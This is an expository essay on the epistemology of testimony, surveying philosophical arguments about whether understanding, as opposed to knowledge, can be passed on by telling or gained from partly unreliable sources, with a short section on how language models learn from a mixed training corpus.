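# Whether understanding can be acquired from testimony and from sources of mixed reliability

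## What testimony, understanding and mixed sources are

In philosophy, testimony is telling someone something, in speech or writing, so that they may come to believe it on the teller's word. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or a friend's weekend comes from what others have said or written. Philosophers agree that people learn facts this way, but disagree about whether people can also gain understanding from testimony. Many hold that a speaker can pass on the fact that one thing caused another, but that each hearer has to come to understand the matter independently.

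In a 2010 book with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock, Duncan Pritchard gave an example that later writers keep returning to and that Boyd quotes at length in *Testifying Understanding*. A parent understands why the family's house burned down, and when his young son asks, the parent says that the wiring was faulty. The boy can now repeat the right answer, but he has no conception of how faulty wiring might start a fire. So, according to Pritchard, he knows the cause but does not understand why the house burned down.

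The boy has gained propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is so. He knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. He lacks explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is so and includes seeing how the cause produced the result. The parent can picture a loose connection heating up until the timber beside it catches fire, while the boy only accepts that the wiring caused the fire. Philosophers say that the parent grasps the connection, meaning that he sees it for himself and can reason with it.

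Someone can also understand a whole subject, such as photosynthesis or the Vietnam War, which is called objectual understanding. Stephen Grimm compares its object to a system whose parts depend on one another. Philosophers disagree about whether it differs from understanding why. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, finds it hard to imagine a person who understands the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains without understanding why or how the Comanche dominated them. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither kind reduces to the other. Both papers treat grasp as central, so the disagreement matters little for finding out whether a learner has any understanding at all. It matters more for judging how much a learner understands, since a person can understand why one house burned down and still be unable to follow a wiring diagram.

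Not everyone accepts the usual verdict on the fire. Hazlett points out that a person in the boy's position could say "I know the wiring caused it, but I don't really know why the house burned down", but could just as naturally say "I understand why it burned down, it was the wiring, but I don't get how the fire started". Alison Hills, whose account of understanding comes next, thinks that "you know why but you don't understand why" sounds perfectly natural to most people. Hazlett replies that it would be interesting to test that. The words "know" and "understand" are poor guides here, so it is safer to ask what the boy can and cannot do.

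### Hills's six abilities

"Grasp" is a metaphor, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* complains that writers who lean on it rarely explain what it amounts to. Hills (2009) is an exception. She holds that a person who grasps why something is so can treat the reason as the reason, and she breaks this down into six abilities. In the case of the fire they come out as follows:

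1. Following another person's explanation of why the house burned down.
2. Explaining the fire in one's own words.
3. Drawing the conclusion from the reason: from the information that the wiring was faulty, concluding that the house burned down, or probably did.
4. Drawing the matching conclusion in a similar case: on hearing that rats have chewed the cables in a barn full of straw, concluding that the barn is likely to burn.
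5. Giving the right reason for the outcome: on hearing that the house burned down, explaining that the wiring was at fault.
6. Giving the right reason for a similar outcome: on hearing that the barn has burned down and what was in it, picking out the chewed cables.

The boy seems to have the fifth ability because he has memorised the answer, and he might imitate the second by saying that "the wires were bad". But he fails with the barn, because nobody has told him about barns and he doesn't know how a damaged cable produces heat. Repeating or rewording an explanation is therefore little evidence of understanding, and the fourth and sixth abilities provide most of the evidence. This holds for a schoolchild, an adult reading about a disease or a computer program trained on text, although the program's training text may have included the supposedly new case.

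Hills adds that people have these abilities to different degrees, so understanding can be partial, and that some cases may require further abilities. One candidate is the ability to say what would have happened had things been different, which Grimm makes central. On his account, someone who has properly grasped a structure can anticipate how changing one part will, or will not, change the others. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and work out which changes would leave it running. The parent can likewise say whether the house would have survived if the electricity had been off that night. Hills does not list this ability separately, though someone with the fourth ability on her list should usually have it.

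Philosophers dispute whether abilities of this kind make up understanding or only result from it. Hills takes the first view. Christoph Kelp argues against all such accounts by imagining a being that knows everything, including which propositions follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He says this being would understand everything, so exercising the abilities cannot be part of understanding. Defenders can reply that knowing every proposition would not by itself amount to understanding. They could also reply that an ability someone never uses is still an ability. The second reply seems better, since Hills requires only that the person be able to do these things.

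Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa raise a different doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021). They grant that understanding involves abilities but deny that this sets it apart from knowledge. Sullivan notes that knowing a traffic light is red already requires an ability to get the colour right when it changes. If they are correct, the difference between the parent and the boy may be one of degree.

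The list can still be used to judge whether someone understands. If the abilities make up understanding, a learner who has all of them understands. If they only result from understanding, having them is good evidence of it, but a learner without them could conceivably still understand. This is very unlikely for a child who cannot say anything about barns.

### What pessimists claim

Pessimism about testimonial understanding is the view that understanding does not pass by telling in the way that propositional knowledge does. Optimism is the view that it can. Myles Burnyeat stated the pessimist position in 1980: "Understanding is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is." Hazlett stresses that the pessimist's claim is comparative. Both camps assume that knowledge passes by telling, and they disagree about whether understanding passes in the same way. An obstacle that affects both,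 such as a hearer not knowing the speaker's words, therefore does not support pessimism.

Pessimists accept that teachers can help students understand. Boyd, an optimist, illustrates the view he opposes with an example from baseball. A pitcher deliberately lets a batter walk to first base, and a puzzled spectator asks why anyone would give an opponent a free advance. A friend explains that this batter hits very well, the next one hits poorly, and the team needs only one more out. The spectator has learned several facts, but according to the pessimist, only she can put them together. Linda Zagzebski, a pessimist, allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will acquire it too. But she denies that the teacher can simply give it to the student. Critics have replied to each of the reasons for this denial, which include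 the claims that understanding is a personal achievement and that it consists of skills.

The comparison has limits because propositional knowledge is only one kind of knowledge, and other kinds are also hard to convey by telling. For example, nobody learns what tobacco smells like from a description. Hazlett also sets aside moral, aesthetic, religious and mathematical understanding, because each raises its own difficulties.

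The traditional source for pessimism is a passage in Plato's *Theaetetus* (201b–c). Socrates considers a jury judging a robbery or an assault that only an eyewitness could know about. Skilled speakers persuade the jurors in the short time that the court's clock allows, and the jurors reach the correct verdict. Socrates concludes that they have a true judgment but not *episteme*. Translators long rendered that word as "knowledge", and on that reading the passage now seems wrong, since most philosophers think that an honest witness can give a juror knowledge of who committed a crime. Several scholars of ancient philosophy prefer "understanding", because Plato and Aristotle expected a person with *episteme* to have a systematic grasp of a subject and its causes. That translation makes Plato an early pessimist, but it fits the jury imperfectly, because what the jurors lack is the sight of a single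 event, and a witness who saw the robbery need not understand much about it.

Testimony transmits a state when the hearer, by being told, comes to have a state that the speaker already has, as when the parent knows about the wiring and then the boy does too. It generates a state when the hearer, by being told, gains one that the speaker lacks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Gretchen tells someone that the bakery is closed. If she knows that it is, nobody disputes that her hearer can come to know it too. If she has no good reason for saying so and happens to be right, philosophers disagree about whether the hearer could ever know it on her word. Those who hold that testimony only transmits knowledge say no, since they think a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.

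Hazlett's question concerns transmission alone. Boyd prefers to speak of "acquiring" understanding through testimony, which leaves room for Jennifer Lackey's view that hearers learn from a speaker's words rather than the speaker's state of mind. The choice of verb matters because many texts have no author who understands the subject. A copyist or a committee can produce a good explanation of how wiring starts fires without understanding it. A reader who comes to understand from such a text has acquired understanding that nobody transmitted.

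### Sources that are partly wrong

The pessimist's problem arises even when the speaker is honest, expert and clear, but a second problem arises when some sources lack these qualities. Suppose that the boy, now grown, wants to find out about the fire for himself. The investigator's report attributes it to the wiring, a neighbour is sure it was lightning, and a local website has a made-up story about an arsonist. His sources are mixed because one is expert, one is mistaken and one is invented, and they may not be labelled as such. He may end up with the right explanation because he could tell good sources from bad, or because he happened to open the right document first. Philosophers treat this kind of luck as a threat to knowledge but disagree about how much it threatens understanding.

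Errors can also be scattered or coherent. Scattered errors vary from source to source, as when one neighbour blames a fire on lightning, another on a cigarette and a third on the cat. Coherent errors all follow the same false rule or story, as when the whole street repeats a false rumour of arson. A reader who compares sources may notice that scattered errors conflict. Coherent errors lack such conflicts, and they may even supply the kind of connections that a person who understands is supposed to grasp. For example, a well-told arson story explains why the fire started at night and why the back door was open.

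A learner can have some false beliefs about a subject and still understand it, but philosophers disagree about how many and which ones. They allow less error in explanations of single events. Most hold that someone who wrongly believes an arsonist burned a house down does not understand why it burned down, however coherent the story. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a person can understand a whole subject despite false peripheral beliefs, provided that the central beliefs are true. Catherine Elgin allows some error in central beliefs too. A seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes has a central belief wrong, because humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not itself an ape. The child is still better off than one who thinks that humans did not evolve, and Elgin counts this as some understanding of evolution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy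 notes that philosophers have said little about what makes a belief central. This makes Kvanvig's rule hard to apply to a reader who has picked up many errors from different websites.

### How a language model learns from text

The problem of mixed sources arises on a very large scale in language models. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a huge set of numbers, and training adjusts them. The training text is called the corpus. A large model's corpus includes much of the public web, so it contains both textbooks and investigators' reports and novels, jokes, rumours and deliberate lies.

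In pretraining, the first stage, the model goes through the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, this produces a program that can continue almost any passage plausibly. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so the report and the arson story change the parameters by the same rule. But the corpus does contain clues to the quality of its sources, such as the layout of a journal article or a correction posted under a false claim, and a model that uses those clues will predict the text better.

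Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of text that developers choose, such as questions paired with good answers. Researchers also use it in experiments, where they can plant known errors or invented facts in the text to see what the model does with them.

Developers of leading models usually add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as solving an equation with a known solution or writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This is closer to practice than to being told, since the feedback depends on whether the answer works and not on an author's word. When a model with this training explains a new case correctly, its success may come from the practice as much as from the reading, so the clearest tests of what text alone can teach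 use models that have not had this training.

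## Arguments that understanding cannot be passed on by telling, and the replies

Pessimists, who deny that words alone can give understanding, have offered at least six arguments for their view. Hazlett reconstructs five of them as premises and a conclusion, and rejects them all. The sixth took hold among scholars of Plato around 1980 and has influenced many later pessimists.

### Seeing a connection for oneself

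Burnyeat's example is a schoolboy with a proof. His teacher tells him that certain lines prove a theorem, he has good reason to believe her, and so he knows that they prove it. He may still not see how the lines hang together, and Burnyeat holds that he can only do that for himself. Zagzebski likewise writes that the hearer's own mind has to do the work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Understanding something requires seeing for oneself how its parts connect.
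2. Nobody can see a connection on someone else's behalf.
3. Therefore nobody can give another person understanding by telling.

Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, illustrates the point with a sum. People can believe on a teacher's word that seven and five necessarily make twelve, but they cannot see the necessity that way. Alexander Nehamas, another scholar of Plato, thought the same about rules. A pupil can memorise a teacher's rules for getting from one step to the next and still be unable to apply them.

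Hazlett replies that nobody can believe something on another's behalf either. When a friend says that a meeting is off, the hearer forms the belief herself, but she still gets her knowledge from her friend. A pessimist could answer that belief comes almost automatically when a trusted speaker says something clear, while seeing a connection often doesn't come at all. Grimm, who used the same argument in earlier work, still thinks that no amount of coaxing can guarantee that a hearer sees a connection. But he now replies that a hearer with the right preparation often sees it easily, and that a hearer without it may not even gain knowledge.

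Hazlett also objects to the form of arguments like this one. Even if understanding requires something no speaker can supply, speakers may still be able to pass on understanding, because the thing may be only a precondition or a consequence of it. Propositional knowledge also has preconditions and consequences that speakers don't supply. Nobody can know that whales are mammals without the concept of a mammal, and Hazlett thinks that testimony does not transmit concepts. Anyone who knows that Anna and Ben are both ill can infer that Ben is ill, and that ability doesn't come from the speaker either. Yet speakers pass on such knowledge all the time. The pessimist therefore has to show that what no speaker can supply is part of understanding itself.

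It seems easy to show that seeing connections is a part of understanding, since many philosophers count grasp as a part of it. But Hazlett's objection can be taken further than he takes it. On most accounts belief is a part of knowledge, and the hearer supplies the belief. So a hearer can gain a state by testimony while contributing part of it herself, as long as hearing the speaker is enough to make her contribute it. Whether hearing an explanation is enough to make someone see a connection depends on the explanation and the hearer. The example of the boy whose father blames the wiring for the fire shows only that hearing an explanation is sometimes not enough.

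### Achievements and easy understanding

Pritchard holds that understanding is an achievement in a demanding sense. A person has what he calls a strong achievement when she succeeds through ability and either overcomes a significant obstacle or uses a significant level of ability. Hazlett builds the following argument from this idea:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gains on another's word is an intellectual achievement.
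3. Therefore nobody gains understanding on another's word.

Pritchard discusses a case from Jennifer Lackey that makes the claim about testimony look plausible. Jenny arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult she meets for directions to the Sears Tower. She now knows where it is, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by.

The usual reply is that some understanding takes no effort. Hazlett imagines coming home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog chewing a scrap of it. He understands at once what happened to the pillow, and it would be odd to congratulate him. Nobody tells him anything, but Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* gives similar cases with a speaker. Someone who has never played the early video game Pong understands how to play it when told to move the paddle to hit the square. Someone who wonders why a friend left home early understands when the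 friend mentions roadworks and the morning traffic. Boyd thinks that in such cases the hearer grasps the connection just by working out what the speaker means. In the second case, she already knows how roadworks delay people, so the new fact fits into connections she already grasps.

How easy something is to understand also depends on the person. An experienced boxer who is told that fighting a left-hander is just like fighting a right-hander, except that she has to counter the other hand, may understand immediately what to do. A beginner told the same thing may need weeks of sparring to understand it.

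A defender of Pritchard could say that if these cases involve no achievement, they involve no understanding. Boyd answers with Pritchard's own example of the golfer Tiger Woods, who sinks long putts with ease. Pritchard still counts the putt as a strong achievement because it draws on great ability. Woods also overcame many obstacles to acquire that ability. By the same reasoning, a physicist who understands a new result as soon as a colleague describes it has achieved something. If ease disqualified her, greater expertise would make her less able to gain new understanding, which seems wrong. Boyd can therefore concede the Pong case, if he has to, and still maintain that the physicist gains understanding.

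Boyd and Hazlett also deny that knowledge from testimony is always easy. The hearer needs the right concepts. Grimm points out that someone told that phonemes can take variant allophones won't know this unless she has some idea of what phonemes and allophones are. The hearer also has to work out what the speaker means. If a friend says "there isn't any food, let's order a pizza", it takes some skill to tell whether he means his own food, his housemate's as well, or only food he is willing to share. Finally, she has to judge whether to trust the speaker. Philosophers disagree about how much work this takes. Robert Audi compares the hearer's judgment to a trapdoor that stays open unless something seems wrong, while Elizabeth Fricker thinks hearers should evaluate the speaker throughout the conversation.

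Hazlett concludes that the pessimist needs a sense of "achievement" in which understanding always counts as an achievement and testimonial knowledge never does, and he doubts that there is such a sense. Some writers put the point in terms of credit, saying that other people can put someone in a position to understand but the accomplishment is her own. Malfatti's *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* attributes this view to several prominent authors. It fits the physicist better than it fits the person who asks about the traffic, who deserves about as much credit for understanding why her friend left early as Jenny does for knowing where the tower is.

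### Abilities and practice

Hills, who breaks grasp down into six abilities, points out that hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bicycle from a textbook, and that expert advice usually works only together with practice. This suggests another argument:

1. Understanding consists, at least in part, of intellectual abilities.
2. People acquire abilities by practice, and no speaker can transmit them by testimony.
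3. Therefore no speaker can transmit understanding by testimony.

Hazlett thinks that the abilities are consequences of understanding. People can explain climate change, and predict how a new policy would affect it, because they understand why it is happening. People sometimes come to understand a thing by trying to explain it, which seems to put the ability first. Hazlett compares them to a guest groping for the light switch in a dark hotel room. Once she finds the switch, she knows where it is, and so she is able to find it from then on. In the same way, someone may stumble through an explanation, understand as a result, and afterwards be able to explain. This will not persuade anyone who agrees with Hills about what understanding consists of, so it matters more whether abilities always need practice.

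Some abilities do seem to be passed on by telling. Hazlett describes the cook Jacques Pépin's test for how well meat is done. When the index finger lightly touches the thumb, the muscle below the thumb feels as firm as rare meat. With the middle finger added, it feels like medium rare meat, and so on to the little finger for well done. A reader can use the test correctly the first time. Grimm mentions a near-beginner who makes a passable chicken tikka masala by following a friend's instructions.

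Adam Carter and Ted Poston, who argue that testimony does not easily transfer practical knowledge, answer such cases with the example of an expert fisherman who learns a new knot from a friend's description. They say that he already knew how to tie knots and only applied this skill to a new case. Grimm replies that his beginner had hardly any cooking skill to apply. She could follow directions, but it is implausible that making a curry and mixing a cocktail are both just refinements of that one ability.

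Carter and Poston are probably right that Pépin's readers bring something with them, since they can already compare how firm two things feel. That doesn't help the pessimist much, because listeners bring a great deal to explanations too. Suppose the father in the house-fire example had explained that electricity runs through wires, that a damaged wire can get as hot as the ring on a cooker, and that a wire that hot can set fire to the wood beside it. A child who knew that hot things start fires could then draw the right conclusion about the barn with the chewed cables, without practice. The original boy cannot, because he heard the cause but none of the steps between it and the fire. Experiments are needed to find out how often real listeners and readers manage this.

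### Feelings and first-hand experience

Coming to understand something puzzling often brings a feeling of things clicking into place. One argument for pessimism treats this feeling as essential:

1. Understanding requires a felt sense of understanding.
2. No speaker can transmit a feeling by testimony.
3. Therefore no speaker can transmit understanding by testimony.

Hazlett's general objection, that the "a-ha" feeling is a result of understanding and not a part of it, works well here. He imagines pulling out of the driveway in an old car that lurches and strains, and suddenly realising that the parking brake is on. The "a-ha" comes because he has understood what is wrong with the car. With the chewed pillow there is no such feeling at all.

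People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. *On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti 2019) describes a beginner in astronomy who wonders why some planets seem to reverse direction in the sky. Someone tells her that these planets move in small circles while travelling in a large circle around the earth. She would now expect the reversal, and she feels that she understands it. But the planets go around the sun, and the small circles don't exist.

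A different argument starts from Plato's jurors, who did not see the crime. Philosophers use "acquaintance" to mean direct experience of something, such as walking the streets of Kinshasa.

1. Understanding is a kind of acquaintance with its object.
2. No speaker can make a hearer acquainted with something by testimony.
3. Therefore no speaker can transmit understanding by testimony.

Hazlett accepts that speakers cannot pass on acquaintance, since nobody becomes acquainted with a city by hearing about it. But people understand why historical events happened without having lived through them, and a parent can understand why the ice cream has run out without having seen the children take it. It is also not clear what acquaintance with natural selection would be.

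A pessimist could say instead that acquaintance is the only adequate basis for understanding. The parent is a counterexample to this as well, because he infers what happened from the empty freezer. People may have to see some things before they understand them, and Hazlett suggests the Triangle Offense in basketball as an example. But people also have to see some things before they can know them, so this doesn't distinguish understanding from propositional knowledge.

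### Diagrams, stories and explanations

Zagzebski points out that people often represent what they understand with maps, graphs, diagrams and models, in addition to sentences or in place of them. Hazlett turns this into an argument:

1. Understanding is non-propositional.
2. Everything that testimony conveys is propositional.
3. Therefore testimony does not convey understanding.

The argument from diagrams depends on what counts as a proposition. If a proposition must have the structure of a sentence, then plenty of ordinary knowledge is non-propositional too. Hazlett knows where Traverse City is, but he can only convey it by pointing to a spot on his hand, which works because the lower part of Michigan is shaped like a mitten. If a proposition is anything that can be true or false, then a map can express one, and diagrams do not show that understanding is non-propositional.

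Hazlett also rejects the argument's picture of testimony, in which a speaker asserts something and the hearer believes it. He calls this the overly simple model. People also tell each other things in other ways. A storyteller can describe a town as a series of driving instructions, so that the listener comes to see it as a driver would. A speaker can show what he means by saying "he danced like this" and then dancing. An explanation can use a comparison, as when Hitchcock explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that explodes with one that doesn't. It can also use conversation. In Adam Green's example, a friend asks a father whether his daughter is an introvert, and the father replies that she steals the show at dinner parties but that the parties exhaust her. This answer helps the friend understand the daughter better than a yes or no would.

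A pessimist could define testimony to exclude explanations that give understanding, but Hazlett thinks that would make pessimism uninteresting. He proposes three marks of testimony instead. The hearer would give up what she has gained if the speaker turned out not to be credible. If someone challenges her, she may refer the challenger to the speaker for the evidence. She may also blame the speaker if what she accepted turns out to be wrong. Someone who accepts a conclusion because of a good argument does not stand in this relation to the person who gave it. Hazlett claims that all three marks are sometimes present when a person comes to understand something from an explanation.

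The mark about referring challenges to the speaker is the hardest one to defend. Suppose the boy repeats his father's account, and a friend asks how bad wiring can start a fire. If the boy can only say "ask my father", he doesn't understand why the house burned down, just as the pessimist claims. If he can describe the hot wire and the wood himself, he can answer without his father. He would still refer the friend to his father for evidence that the wiring was faulty, since he accepts the facts on his father's word and sees for himself only how they connect.

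Hazlett could reply that every explanation stops somewhere. The boy may understand the fire quite well even if he takes his father's word that a current heats a wire and has no idea why it does. This reply seems right, but it makes understanding on trust a matter of degree. The more follow-up questions a person can answer before she has to defer to someone else, the more she understands.

### Corkscrews and train announcements

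Grimm approaches the dispute by asking what it is to pass something on. A host who hands a guest a corkscrew has clearly transmitted it. If the host takes it apart and hands over the pieces, the guest will think he is joking. Grimm calls the first case pure transmission, because the receiver has to do little or nothing. Other transmission requires some work from the receiver, and the more the receiver has to assemble, the less the giver seems to have transmitted the thing at all. According to Grimm, pessimists think of propositional knowledge as a whole corkscrew and of understanding as a box of parts.

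Grimm thinks that they are wrong about both knowledge and understanding. Hearers always do some work to gain knowledge, so he calls pure transmission by testimony a myth. And they sometimes need to do very little to gain understanding. While waiting at Paddington Station in London, he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross and that a 205 bus was waiting upstairs to the left. Grimm says that this gave everyone on the platform an understanding of the delay and the know-how to reach King's Cross. His evidence is that they all went upstairs and found the bus, though this is better evidence of the know-how than of the understanding. Shorter exchanges provide clearer cases, such as "Why are you late?" "Traffic."

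Grimm thinks philosophers have missed this because they compare easy cases of knowledge with hard cases of understanding. Physicists don't normally try to explain quantum mechanics to nine-year-olds, just as people don't normally give directions in a language the listener doesn't speak. He thinks the difference between knowledge and understanding seems to disappear if both cases assume a well-prepared hearer.

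A pessimist can answer that the understanding in these cases is slight. The passengers have no idea what the illness was, and a diner who learns that there are jalapeños in the pot may know nothing about how they make food hot. Grimm replies that slight understanding can still be passed on, just as a mild case of flu can. He adds that the passengers can now rule out a strike, a terrorist incident and faulty equipment. But the boy in the house-fire example can also rule out causes, including lightning and arson. If ruling out other causes is enough for a little understanding, the boy has a little too. If the boy has none, the passengers' understanding must come from something else.

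A better answer for the pessimist is that the passengers already grasped almost everything they needed, since they knew roughly how an ill passenger can hold up a train. Grimm agrees that the announcement presupposed this background and only added to it. His comparison seems to favour the pessimist. If a woman's corkscrew is missing a lever and a neighbour gives her one, she ends up with a working corkscrew, but the neighbour gave her only a lever. Hearers need background for propositional knowledge too, but there the speaker states what the hearer comes to know. In this case, the announcer stated a cause, and the passengers supplied the link between the cause and the delay.

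So the pessimist is right about where the grasp came from, but that doesn't show that the announcement failed to give the passengers understanding. They didn't understand why the train was late before the announcement, they did afterwards, and they needed nothing in between. Speakers can also state the link, as the father does when he describes the hot wire, which leaves only smaller and more familiar links for the hearer to supply. But the hearer always has to supply some. Grimm quotes Aristotle's remark that all teaching by way of reasoning presupposes some earlier knowledge, and he suggests that some of this knowledge comes from experience or is innate.

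### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

A hearer might still have gained much of her background from earlier testimony. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, argues that a long course of testimony, such as a series of history lectures or a biology course without laboratory work, can in principle transmit understanding. Following Aristotle, he holds that understanding is systematic knowledge of causes. If telling can pass on other kinds of knowledge, it is puzzling that it should not pass on understanding.

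A pessimist could accept Greco's starting point but say that understanding involves a special kind of knowledge, either acquaintance or know-how, that speakers cannot transmit. Greco doubts that it has to involve either. A woman who knows that a fire set off some gas understands, in a narrow way, why there was an explosion. If she learns about more causes, and deeper ones, she understands more, and she doesn't seem to need acquaintance or know-how at any stage.

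Greco uses "cause" for any way in which one thing depends on another, including the dependence of a whole on its parts and of a theorem on its axioms. On his view, to understand something is to know its place in a network of such relations. His account of transmission starts with a group that shares information, such as a medical research team. The group needs strict standards for accepting new information, but can use looser ones for spreading what it already has. Scientists meet the strict standards when they design and analyse experiments. A lecturer who explains the results is spreading them, and her students gain knowledge by transmission. Greco therefore thinks the intuition behind pessimism is mistaken but contains some truth, because the best teachers also show students how to discover things for themselves.

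Burnyeat's schoolboy is a problem for the view that understanding is knowledge of what depends on what. He knows that the theorem depends on certain lines, but he doesn't understand the proof. Greco's requirement that the knowledge be systematic helps, since a boy who also knows how each line depends on the earlier ones looks much more like someone who understands. Still, a student could memorise each of these facts separately and never connect them. Greco would probably reply that this student's knowledge isn't systematic. But then systematic knowledge requires the student to make the connections, which Burnyeat said nobody could do for him.

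### Trust, and what counts as transmission

In *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, Malfatti (2020) rejects three arguments for pessimism. One is that understanding takes more effort than testimonial knowledge, and another is that testimony alone cannot pass on grasp. The third is that knowledge by testimony depends on a kind of trust that is incompatible with understanding. One way to explain the conflict is that a person who trusts a speaker leaves the reasons to the speaker, while a person who understands sees the reasons herself.

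Gilbertson's *Understanding by Testimony* (2020) replies to Malfatti in the same journal and mostly supports her. He strengthens one of the arguments she rejects so that it avoids her objection. He thinks the stronger version also fails, and that the way it fails suggests that trust is not what prevents understanding from being transmitted, if anything does. He also notes that Malfatti only defends the possibility of transmitting understanding, so he adds a positive argument for it, which rests on a particular view of what understanding is. But he ends with a further challenge to optimists and concludes that transmission remains puzzling even if there is good reason to accept it.

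Part of the disagreement is about the word "transmit". Tanigawa's talk slides, *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?* (2025), describe two conceptions that Malfatti distinguishes. On the strict conception, the hearer depends entirely on the speaker, who deserves all the credit. Hardly any knowledge is transmitted in this way, let alone understanding. On the liberal conception, the speaker's words need only play a robust and salient causal role, and speaker and hearer can share the credit. Malfatti sees no reason to deny that understanding is transmitted in this sense. But pessimists may not deny it either, since the words of Zagzebski's good teacher would often play such a role.

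Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, suggests that both sides may have treated a process with several stages as a single event. She draws on research into how culture spreads, where some theorists stress faithful imitation and others stress how people transform what they receive. She argues that passing on understanding has three stages, which prompt different intuitions about whether it is possible. She also gives a role to delayed vigilance, in which people can do some of the checking after they first hear something and share that work across a community. This would fit the case of a pupil who repeats an explanation for months before it makes sense to her. It would also explain why examples with a single remark and an immediate verdict, like the house fire, favour the pessimist.

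### Moral testimony

Much of the debate began with ethics, where many people feel there is something wrong with adopting a moral view simply because someone else holds it. Hills accepts that testimony can give moral knowledge but denies that it is a good way to gain moral understanding. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong, if it is wrong, should be able to say whether the same reasons apply to fish, or to meat from animals that were not factory farmed. Laura Callahan adds that moral understanding involves emotional and motivational dispositions, which testimony cannot transmit either. Hazlett's objection applies here too, since a person's feelings about cruelty might result from understanding why it is wrong. Grimm thinks that whether testimony can convey moral understanding depends on the hearer, who may need to respond with the right feelings and desires as well as the right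 inferences. Croce (2020), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, argues that philosophers should stop using claims about whether moral understanding is transmissible to support their own accounts of what it is. That seems sensible, since those claims are as disputed as the accounts. People are also wary of taking philosophical views on trust, and Gaultier (2025), in *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony and the Place of Understanding in Philosophy*, explains this by the central place of understanding in philosophy. Ethics and philosophy are poor guides to whether testimony can convey understanding of everyday matters, such as why a train is late, because people may want to think moral and philosophical questions through for reasons unrelated to whether testimony could answer them.

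### What survives of pessimism

Tanigawa accepts that some understanding is easy, that some testimonial knowledge is hard, and that testimony transmits understanding in the liberal sense. He still defends pessimism about understanding as compared with knowledge. To argue for this, he distinguishes objective justification, which reliably links a belief to the truth, from subjective justification, which a belief has when it meets the person's own standards for what is true. Someone with a reliable hunch that it will rain tomorrow has only objective justification. On Tanigawa's view, she knows that it will rain but doesn't understand it.

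1. Speakers cannot transmit subjective justification by testimony in the sense in which they can transmit objective justification.
2. Knowledge requires objective justification, and understanding requires subjective justification.
3. Therefore speakers cannot transmit understanding by testimony in the sense in which they can transmit knowledge.

One objection is that a speaker can share her reasons as well as her conclusion. Tanigawa replies that this is only indirect transmission, because whether the reasons justify the belief for the hearer depends on the hearer's background and abilities. Objective justification, by contrast, passes to the hearer whenever the exchange succeeds.

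Grimm would say that this makes the hearer's preparation part of a successful exchange for knowledge but not for understanding. The complaint is fair, but the same standard can apply to both. Suppose an exchange succeeds when the hearer understands the words and has good reason to believe them. If the speaker knows what she is talking about, the hearer in such an exchange will normally gain knowledge but may not gain understanding.

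Malfatti's 2019 paper questions the best-known example of this, in which a father tells his five-year-old son that faulty wiring caused the fire in their house. She suggests that the boy may not understand the words, since he has no idea what faulty wiring is, and so may not gain the knowledge either. But the example works just as well with an older child who knows that wires carry electricity and that the ones in his house were broken, but thinks that broken wires just make the lights go out. He understands his father's statement and has good reason to believe it, so he can know that the wiring caused the fire without seeing how it could have.

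On Malfatti's account, a person understands something when it fits into the web of things she already accepts. She could have predicted it from the rest, it doesn't contradict the rest, and it has a place among them. A person can come to know a single fact on an expert's word without changing her other beliefs, but she can rarely come to understand it that way. For example, a history student may believe that an absolute king was above the law. If she then hears that Louis XVI died because a court condemned him, she may know the cause of his death and be more confused than before. Her teacher has to find out what she believes and help her revise it.

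These replies refute the claim that testimony can only lay the groundwork for understanding. A prepared hearer can come to understand why a train is late from one sentence, and a good explanation can prepare a hearer who wasn't ready. Boyd concedes that no single conversation will give a beginner an understanding of quantum mechanics, but attributes this to the difficulty of the subject. A narrower claim about how far a person can rely on someone else still holds. She can know that a cause produced an effect while relying entirely on the speaker for the connection between them, but to understand why it did, she has to see at least some of that connection herself.

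## Teachers who do not believe or understand what they teach

A hearer has to see some connections for herself, but the speaker who helps her may not need to see them. Philosophers first discussed this possibility for knowledge, where many accept two principles about testimony. The sufficiency principle is that a hearer comes to know something if a speaker who knows it tells her, and she believes it on the speaker's word and has no reason for doubt. The necessity principle is that a hearer can come to know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare the speaker to someone who offers to pay another person's bar tab, which gets paid if he has the money and not otherwise.

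Both principles sound right for knowledge, but only the necessity principle sounds right for understanding, since a listener can fail to understand even a clear explanation. It seems obvious that the speaker must understand the subject, because people who are puzzled by something turn to someone who understands it better. Malfatti (2019) argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* that this is not always true. She models her argument on a well-known example about knowledge.

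### A teacher who rejects evolution

*On Testimony and Transmission*, by Carter and Nickel, quotes in full an example from Jennifer Lackey. Stella teaches fourth grade and believes on faith that God created human beings. She admits the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable books, writes careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey thinks the children now know this but Stella does not, because knowing something requires believing it.

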